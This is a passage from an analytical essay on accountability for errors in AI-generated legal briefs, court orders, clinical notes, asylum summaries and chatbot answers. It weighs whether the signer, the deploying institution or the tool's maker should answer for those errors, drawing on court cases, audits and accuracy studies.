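In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements in a brief by Heather Hersh. Some concerned the case's own history, such as the claim that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, when the other side had served one. Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the summaries on the free legal websites she named and found none of the false passages. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

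The lawyer in *Fivehouse*, Rudy Renfer, had spent 17 years of a 30-year career in the US Attorney's Office, which represents the federal government in court. He first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. He later testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The Justice Department fired him the day after his hearing, according to news reports that the court cited. The judge limited the sanction to a reprimand partly because he had lost his job.

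The North Carolina court also found that Renfer had acted knowingly, because he chose to use the tool and file the result. That stretches the meaning of "knowingly", since a person can deliberately file a document without knowing that it is false. Renfer's later conduct supports the finding better, because he passed up several chances to explain where the false passages came from.

*Leiske* shows how a correction can make an error harder to find. After the other side complained of invented quotations, Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. A reader can disprove a false quotation by searching the case for the words, but has to understand the whole decision to know that a paraphrase is wrong. Rollo maintained at first that the cases were real and supported his arguments.

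Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the search tool he used. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay the $2,500 himself. She spared the firm because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

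The law firm Kegler Brown reports that appeals courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how severely to punish a breach. In these three rulings, the penalty depended heavily on how the lawyer behaved after someone noticed the error. That gives signers a strong reason to admit errors, and perhaps a weaker reason to look for them before filing.

### Misgrounded answers

A general chatbot may produce a case name from memory. Research tools built for lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation on a legal database, so the cases they cite usually exist. But an answer may still not match the case it links to. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford called such answers "misgrounded" in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025).

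They checked whether each answer was correct about the law, and whether it cited a source that supported its main factual statements. An answer that cited no source for those statements was ungrounded, and one whose source did not support them was misgrounded. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. An answer that stated the law correctly therefore still counted as a hallucination if it cited a case that did not establish the point. Renfer's legal positions were likewise sound, but the cases his brief cited did not contain the holdings he attributed to them.

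This kind of error matters even when the law is stated correctly, because lawyers and judges use a citation to decide how much weight a statement deserves. It is also hard to spot. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition passes a search in KeyCite, a service that shows whether a decision is still good law. Skimming the case may even confirm that it concerns a related subject.

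In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main US suppliers of legal research. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The suppliers have since changed their products, so these rates are out of date.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem has become smaller and subtler but has not disappeared. In 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, tested AI-written briefs against real US case law. According to Hicks's summary, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or gave up points the client did not need to concede. These are mostly failures of legal judgment, so the test does not give an updated rate of misgrounding.

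Filed briefs show that specialist legal tools can still misstate sources. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer drafted a criminal appeal with CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. His opening brief contained three quotations that were not in the sources he named, and his briefs misrepresented two of the court's earlier rulings, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal, the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports.

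### Two judges who withdrew their orders

Judges sign documents too, and theirs have legal force. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the orders' errors in a speech that the committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. It misstated case law, contained false quotations and attributed words to the defendants that they had apparently never used. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted a statute. It also cited evidence that was not in the record and sworn declarations by people who appeared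 nowhere in the case.

Defence lawyers raised the errors in both cases, and the judges later explained them in letters to the office that administers the federal courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of the judge's office and the school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", the court's file on the case. A finding-aid view treats this kind of task as harmless, but the resulting order included people who were not in the file.

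Each judge described the published text as an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that both had signed the rulings, and by signing, each vouched for a review that had not taken place. The court in *Fivehouse* later gave a lawyer little credit for a similar explanation.

Neither letter mentions a penalty for the judge. Rule 11 covers lawyers and litigants, so nobody could have fined the judges under it. Both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the conduct of the intern or the clerk. Grassley thanked them for accepting responsibility, but argued that it didn't matter who had used the tool. Lawyers cannot blame a paralegal for a bad brief, and judges issue orders in their own names. He also worried that someone without a lawyer might never have exposed the errors.

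Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and has staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. Checking the printouts should expose a false holding, but most of the errors in Wingate's order concerned the parties and the evidence. To catch those, the second clerk would also have to compare the draft with the case file.

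The judges removed the faulty orders from public view. Grassley asked them to put the originals back on the docket to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate declined because he feared that people might cite a flawed order in later cases. The court clerk's office keeps a copy, and another is an exhibit to a motion. Grassley's and Wingate's concerns are both legitimate, and a court could meet them by leaving the order on the docket with a clear notice that it has no force.

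### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas blaming this person protects the system and the people who built it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the command to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, when it was stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on them.

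A citation link can mislead in the same way. It shows that the tool found a document, but a busy reader may take it to mean that the document supports the sentence. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports another case, in which a lawyer for the insurer State Farm wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. The law holds her responsible for the misunderstanding, though the product's design or marketing may have encouraged it.

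The signer may not have used the tool. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority, though it released one of them from further sanctions. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer received a brief from colleagues elsewhere at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had breached the same duty but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

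Holding the signer responsible also leaves much of the failure unexplained. In *Fletcher*, the judges put what they called "tremendous effort" into tracing the false passages and could not find their source. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. A court can punish the signer without knowing which tool produced the error, so it often doesn't find out, and a maker who wanted to fix the fault would learn little from the ruling. A fine also doesn't compensate anyone harmed. Hersh and Rollo paid theirs to the court. If a false summary injured Mrs K, she would have to bring a separate negligence claim.

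Courts reply that signers choose to rely on the tool. Renfer could have asked for more time to rewrite his brief, and Rollo knew more about AI than most of his colleagues. The Three Mile Island operators could not go and look at the valve, but a lawyer can open *Lewis v. Brown & Root* and see within minutes that the court upheld the sanctions. The reply is convincing where the signer chose the tool, had time to check and could reach the source. It also assumes that a careful reader would notice the error, which is less certain when a summary changes one date among many.

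Many clinicians have less choice than lawyers about whether to use AI. A lawyer can usually draft and file a brief without it. A hospital doctor's employer may have already built a summary tool into the record system and shortened appointments because of the time the tool is supposed to save. A doctor who still opens every original note will make the clinic run late.

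## The view that the institution using the tool answers for it

On this view, a hospital that gives its doctors a summary tool should answer for what the tool writes about patients, even when a doctor has signed the note.

### What the institution controls

An institution makes most of the choices that determine how much harm a bad summary can do. It picks the product, decides which staff will use it on which records, and often approves the standing instructions for what the model should include. It also sets the workload, which affects how much time staff have to check summaries.

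The institution can also find patterns across cases. A doctor who corrects a wrong date fixes one note, but a hospital that counted such corrections could learn that its tool often gets dates wrong. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding (the protection of children and vulnerable adults), warns in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that few organisations would notice such a pattern. Reviewers fix a draft and move on, he writes, and the finished file looks the same whether the tool was right or a careful colleague corrected it. An unreliable tool can therefore look reliable as long as staff keep catching its mistakes.

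The strongest argument for this view is that the institution has a duty to the person in the record. Mrs K has no contract with the company that made the summariser and may never learn its name, but the hospital and the GP's practice both owe her a duty of care. Hopkins writes of public services that "a supplier cannot carry a public duty". A child protection agency that buys software to draft its reports still has to protect the child.

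### Accuracy and rectification in data protection law

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already puts much of this responsibility on the institution. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller". A supplier that handles the data only on the controller's instructions is a "processor" and has narrower duties. The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and must be able to show that it complies. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

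Even if the hospital's note about Mrs K is correct, an incorrect summary of it is also personal data, since it names her and describes her treatment. This weakens an argument the hospital might make, that it holds accurate data about her because anyone can open the note. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, takes a similar view. It treats personal information that an AI tool generates as a new "collection" of information. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) repeats that position. An agency therefore has to take care over the accuracy of the new text, however good the original file is.

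Legal accuracy is closer to truth than to faithfulness to the source, so a summary that copied a mistake in the hospital's note would still be inaccurate. The two standards usually coincide when a record reports what somebody said. If an asylum seeker describes an arrest in May, a summary that moves it to March misreports the account, even if an official doubts the account and nobody knows when the arrest took place.

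Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to rectification, so Mrs K could require the controller to correct the test date. The right also covers data that are incomplete for their purpose, so she could ask it to add the slow clotting. The controller normally has a month to respond. It must pass the correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She can also ask it to restrict its use of the summary while it checks her complaint.

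These rules formally cover most of the duty to correct an error, but Mrs K can dispute the summary only if she knows it exists. She has a right to request copies of her data, though few people request a document they have never heard of. The accuracy principle depends heavily on what steps were reasonable, so one wrong date doesn't by itself prove that the hospital broke the law. The GDPR also protects only information about identifiable people, so it would not help a traveller whom a chatbot misinformed about an airline's refund policy.

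### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, keeps a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and other health workers can buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines how the agency chose them. Every bidder ran recordings of the same two simulated consultations through its product and submitted the resulting notes, which medical professionals checked for accuracy and completeness. All 20 companies that won approval had submitted notes with errors.

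| Type of error | What the evaluators found | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Fabrication | Invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found" | 9 |
| Omission | Key details of the patient's mental health missing in at least one test | 17 |

Six of the 17 vendors in the last row missed some or all of the mental health details in both tests.

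The evaluators recorded these errors before the province approved the products, but the scoring gave them little weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Bidders needed 371 points overall but had no minimum for accuracy, so a company could score zero on it and still win approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy. The companies also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that a company could have processed the recordings several times.

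The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and requiring live demonstrations. They also wanted the software to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note. Supply Ontario refused to change the weight, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together gave accuracy enough weight. It agreed to set minimum scores, to consider live demonstrations and to study whether vendors could build in the confirmation step.

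The minimum scores matter more than the weight. A product that records the wrong drug can offset a low score on a heavily weighted criterion by doing well elsewhere, unless that criterion has a required minimum. In its response, Supply Ontario explains the new minimums only as a way to emphasise security and privacy. Unless they also cover accuracy, a future bidder could still win with notes as poor as these.

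One critic of the audit, Toronto health consultant Will Falk, argues in *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that it judged a 2024 purchase and that newer scribes are better. He is right that the audit's counts don't describe the tools doctors use now. They don't give an error rate for the older tools either, because each vendor processed only two recordings. But they are good evidence about the buyer, which the auditors were examining.

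Falk also called the findings old news, because "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". That assumption makes the signer responsible again, rather than the institution. Ontario approved products that had recorded the wrong drug in its own test. It left doctors to catch the next mistake but did not require them to confirm that they had checked. A patient who read the note might well notice the wrong drug, but would first have to ask for a copy. Because the test patients were simulated, Supply Ontario has had to answer only to the auditors, for how it ran the purchase.

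A later national programme took more care. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, offered free scribe licences to up to 10,000 clinicians, and outside advisers joined vendor testing and live demonstrations before it approved any products. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that the programme has supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated the tool valuable. That is a good reason to keep buying scribes, but clinicians can like a tool without noticing the errors in its notes.

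### A child protection report in Victoria

In 2023 a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. Child protection staff had heard that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes, and one part of the report described this. A later part listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that it said showed how well the parents supported the child's development.

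According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), a team manager reviewed and approved the report before it went to court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and the weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report, replaced it, told the people affected and notified the regulator. The errors did not change the court's decisions about the child.

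OVIC held the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing to account. Under the signer's rule, the inquiry could have ended with the manager, or with the worker, who resigned. Victoria's privacy law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. The department cited its technology policy, its privacy training and a code of conduct, but OVIC found these too general to teach staff how to use a new kind of tool. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both duties, and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. The department accepted that it had breached the law.

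The department could correct the report but could not fully explain it, because the worker's prompts were in a ChatGPT account that neither the department nor OVIC could see. The worker denied entering personal information, but OVIC inferred from the report's contents and colleagues' accounts that this was untrue. Senior staff then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, though they sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from the tool or from poor practice. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in six months. The department emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

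These figures weaken the defence that an institution answers only for tools it has bought. The department had not chosen ChatGPT, but it had left staff free to use it without specific rules, and the resulting text went into its files. The department could not have relied on the family to find the error, because the parents had little reason to dispute a mistake in their favour and the child was too young to dispute anything.

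### AI notes in British social work

British councils now buy AI note-taking tools for their social workers. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of their use at 17 councils in England and Scotland. Social workers said the tools reduced paperwork and let them pay more attention to the person in front of them. But one reported that a tool's summary indicated suicidal thoughts when the person had never mentioned any. The interviews show that such errors occur, but not how often.

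Checking took anywhere from a few minutes to an hour. The British Association of Social Workers has heard of employers disciplining staff who missed errors in AI notes. In those cases the worker answered for the error, though the council had chosen the tool and set the caseload. Discipline may be fair if the worker ignored a clear instruction and had time to follow it, but a council that never specified what a proper check involves has a much weaker case for it.

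The person described could recognise a false report of suicidal thoughts at once, but only after obtaining the file. Until then, other professionals may rely on the report. A parent might face questions about their mental health at a later assessment without knowing why.

### Asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in two offices. Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed 9% for inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases without a summary. In the other cases, officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%.

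The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. That result is reassuring about summaries that specialists have already approved, but it is little evidence of what happens when officials receive the faulty 9% as well. The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials reported that the lack of references reduced the time they saved.

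The tool went into general use in April 2026. That month, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). But specialists no longer check every summary. They examined 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed the first assessment, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 56 that went to a second stage, 30 failed, or 15% of the whole sample.

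The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended, obtained many of these details through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the group puts the sample at 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. The true share could be different, because the group estimated the total number of summaries from the number of asylum cases.

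The failure rates before and after the rollout may not be comparable, because the reviewers may have applied different standards. Under the department's current rule, quoted in Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score. A summary that omitted an arrest central to the claim could therefore pass if the rest was consistent and the specialists still found it useful.

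The Home Office defends the tool as a finding aid. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only "to assist in navigating interview records and policy information". Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, since a good overview can help someone read a long document faster. But officials who read faster because they already know the story may also be less likely to notice errors in the summary.

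Asylum seekers would struggle to find such an error. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not tell them that AI summarised it or show them the summary, as Illingworth explains. Someone whose claim fails can challenge the reasons in the refusal letter, but the letter may not show the summary's influence if it affected only the official's first impression of the case. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which barristers wrote for the campaign, warns that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach UK data protection law. No court has yet ruled on this.

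So far the Home Office has answered mainly to Parliament, where ministers have responded to written questions. It plans no independent audit, and its routine checks cover whether officials considered all the evidence, not whether the summary was right. As of October 2026, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had asked the Open Rights Group for more information but had not confirmed an inspection. Alsherif and Deen (2026) want remedies for applicants the tools may already have affected. To provide those remedies, the Home Office would have to work out which decisions relied on a faulty summary, and it has checked very few.

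### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page on the site, which correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within the 90 days with a screenshot of the chat, but Air Canada refused the request.

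Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 he found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

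Moffatt could have found the error in seconds by following the link. On the finding-aid view, that would have defeated the claim. Rivers saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada wrote both parts and was better placed than any customer to notice the discrepancy.

The tribunal's ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before most companies had adopted large language models, so a person may have written the wrong answer in advance. But the reasoning would apply equally to a model's answer, because it depended on whose website gave the information, not on how the software produced it.

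### Testing a tool that nobody can inspect

Institutions can object that they cannot see inside the model. A hospital cannot find out why the software turned 14 May into 24 May, and the maker may replace the model next month. On this argument, holding the hospital responsible punishes it for a fault it could neither see nor prevent.

A buyer can judge a tool by its output without examining how it works inside. Hospital laboratories check a blood analyser by running samples whose values they already know. A buyer of summary tools can do the same with records whose important facts it has listed beforehand. Ontario's evaluators didn't need access to any model to find that 12 products had recorded the wrong drug. One participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting noted that scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices, so the buyer's test may be the main check on a vendor's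 accuracy claims.

The test has to be large enough. If a tool makes a serious error in a fraction p of its notes, the chance that n test notes include at least one such error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a tool makes a serious error in one note out of ten, a test with two recordings has only a 19% chance of revealing one. If the rate is one in a hundred, a buyer needs 299 notes for a 95% chance of seeing an error. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the evaluators catch every one, so a real test might need more notes. Ontario's two recordings exposed errors in so many products because errors were common. Two recordings would not be enough to show that a much better tool is safe.

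A small clinic cannot mark 300 notes by hand, but a province or a national health service can do it once for everyone. Local staff would still need to test the tool on their own records, because a different note format or set of instructions can change what the model leaves out. They would also need to repeat the test when the maker updates the model. By contrast, the Home Office has ended testing of a second AI tool, which searches and summarises its policy information on asylum seekers' home countries, a minister confirmed in August 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

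A hospital can also use tests to direct staff to the errors that matter. If it learns that its tool is reliable on drug names but poor on dates, it can tell doctors to check every date against the original note. This is more realistic than telling them to check everything, and it depends on information that no individual doctor has.

Even a well-tested tool will sometimes make an error that reaches a patient. A hospital that had tested 300 notes and warned its doctors about dates might have taken every reasonable step that data protection law requires, while Mrs K still suffered a bleed. To receive compensation, she would then have to prove negligence, which good testing makes harder. The hospital could stop using the tool or demand a better one, but it would depend on the maker to retrain the model.

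## The view that the company behind the tool answers for it

On this view, the maker of a summary tool should answer when the tool changes a record, just as a drug company answers for a mislabelled bottle even though a doctor prescribed the drug. A hospital can test the tool, restrict it or stop paying for it, but only the maker can change how the model words a summary. The maker trains the model or selects one to build on, designs the software around it, and decides whether anything compares a finished summary with its source before a doctor sees it.

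The maker can find patterns across hospitals, just as a hospital can find them across its doctors' corrections. If twenty hospitals report the same error, the maker can look for a common cause and repair the tool for all of them. It has a stronger reason to do so if it has to pay for the harm.

Often there is also nobody else to hold accountable. No one signed Google's false answer about the cancelled congressional hearing, and no other institution was behind it. Google's software wrote it and showed it directly to the public.

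### AI assistants, the news and official advice

In December 2024 the BBC let four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity) read its website, which it normally tries to prevent. Staff asked them 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. Journalists who knew the subjects then marked the answers for accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context.

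The BBC published the results in February 2025. The journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or missing from the article. A reader who saw the quotation marks and the BBC's name would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

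The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants, in 14 languages. The results, published in October 2025, showed that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

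The broadcasters marked answers about their own work and compete with the assistants for readers, so they may have marked strictly. Their headline figures include missing context as well as changed facts. The companies have since replaced the models, so the percentages don't describe today's assistants. But the studies show that four large companies released products that often misreported sources the products could read.

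In one of the BBC's examples, Gemini generated an answer in which the National Health Service (NHS) recommended that smokers who want to quit use methods other than vaping. The NHS actually recommends vaping as one way to quit. A smoker might follow the false advice because it carried the NHS's name, and the NHS could do little about it, since its own page was already right.

Naming the wrong authority can mislead even when the advice is real. Health and education policy differ between England and Scotland, for example, so an answer could quote an English rule word for word and still misinform a Scottish parent by attributing it to the Scottish government. The broadcasters' figure for bad sourcing includes wrong attributions, but it covers all kinds of sources, so it doesn't measure how often assistants misattribute government guidance.

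### The error rate that Pieces advertised

The simplest way to hold a maker to account is to challenge what it promises about its product. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patient charts and drafts clinical notes. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024 over the accuracy it had advertised. At least four Texas hospitals had received the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

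Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. Paxton's office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

A rate that low is very hard to establish. A company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. This figure comes from the same formula that gives 299 test notes for an error rate of one in a hundred. The reviewers would also have to agree on what "severe" means.

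Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reports. It paid nothing in the settlement, but if it advertises such figures again, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what they mean and how it calculates them. Holland & Knight (2024) describes these terms as giving consumers more transparency. Because the case settled, no court decided how often the software was wrong.

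Paxton relied on an ordinary consumer protection law, so other states could bring similar cases without waiting for AI legislation. Such cases would help hospitals choose between products. They would do less for patients, because they concern what a company tells buyers about its tool, not what the tool writes about a patient. Mrs K would have received nothing from the settlement. A prosecutor would also have much less to challenge if a company published no error rate.

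### American lawsuits over false answers

Defamation law covers what the tool writes. In the United States, a person who sues must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at least negligent in doing so. For a public figure, negligence is not enough, and they must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The company that makes the tool is not liable if it is immune under Section 230.

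Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had seen in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company sued Google in state court in March 2025, and Google had the case moved to federal court. The complaint alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, linked to several sources for the accusation and that none of them contained it.

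James Keene's defamation suit against Google concerns an AI Overview that allegedly confused him with another man. While in prison for drug offences, Keene helped the FBI by befriending a fellow inmate, Larry Hall, a kidnapper serving a life sentence. Keene alleges that in May 2025 the AI Overview described him as serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that an Illinois judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. In it, he alleges that false statements kept appearing until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

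The repetition matters legally. A model has no knowledge or recklessness for a court to examine, so a plaintiff has to show what people at the company knew. The most obvious evidence is a complaint that the company received and did not act on.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google also failed in July 2026 to end a suit by Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI. Both that ruling and the one in Keene's case let the claims continue without deciding whether Google was liable.

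OpenAI has won a case over a false ChatGPT summary of a court record. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed. The model accurately summarised passages that he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, its first response was that it could not open links, but it then produced a summary in which the complaint accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. The complaint did not mention Walters.

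In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for the company. Riehl had not taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and he had a copy of the complaint and soon found that the answer was false. Walters had also suffered no loss and had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The judge reasoned that holding the company liable merely for releasing a system that can make mistakes would be liability without fault.

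That reasoning doesn't apply well to Wolf River. Riehl doubted the answer and checked it, but Wolf River says its customers believed what they read and took their business elsewhere. The case does show how much this route to holding the company accountable depends on the reader's reaction, since the same false summary can be harmless or ruinous to its subject depending on who sees it and whether they check.

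### When a report of a record loses its protection

The fair report privilege usually protects newspapers from being sued when they repeat damaging accusations in their coverage of trials. It applies to an account of an official document or proceeding if the account is accurate and complete, or a fair abridgement. It exists so that people can learn what courts and governments are doing without attending in person. The details vary between US states, and English law has similar defences.

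The fair report privilege depends on whether a summary is faithful to the record, not on whether the record is true. If the gun-rights group's complaint had accused Walters of embezzlement, an accurate summary of it could have been privileged even if he was innocent. ChatGPT's summary matched nothing in the complaint, so it was not a fair report of it.

Courts generally ask whether an account was substantially accurate, meaning that its errors didn't make it more damaging than the record itself would have been. A summary that gives the wrong date for a hearing would normally keep its protection, but one that changes a single word, turning "charged with fraud" into "convicted of fraud", probably would not. An omission can have the same effect, because a summary that reports the charge but leaves out the acquittal is hardly a fair abridgement.

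*Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) concerned a human writer's restatement of a court judgment. *Time* magazine reported that a court had granted Russell Firestone a divorce because of his wife's cruelty and adultery. The judgment was confusingly written, but it did not find that she had committed adultery. She sued, and a jury awarded her $100,000. The US Supreme Court sent the case back because nobody had properly decided whether *Time* was at fault, but it refused to give inaccurate reports of court proceedings the strong protection that covers criticism of public officials.

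A maker relying on the privilege would have to defend each summary by comparing it with the record. The privilege wouldn't cover an answer based on Wikipedia or a customer forum, since these are not official records.

### German courts and AI Overviews

German courts have gone further than American ones, partly because they apply a different rule. Someone who causes unlawful interference with another person's reputation can be a *Störer* ("disturber"), whom a court can order to stop without finding them at fault. For ordinary search results, Germany's highest civil court requires a search engine to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Four regional courts have considered whether the same rule should apply to AI answers.

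| Court and date | What the AI text contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | A summary about penis enlargement that plastic surgeons considered false | Claim dismissed |
| Munich, May 2026 | Accusations that a publisher ran subscription scams | Google ordered to stop |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Lists of cheap imitations of branded perfumes | Claim dismissed |
| Aachen, September 2026 | Another professor's conviction, attributed to a doctor | Google ordered to stop |

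The Frankfurt judges found that the summary was not false when read in full, but they thought a false AI Overview could breach competition law, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*.

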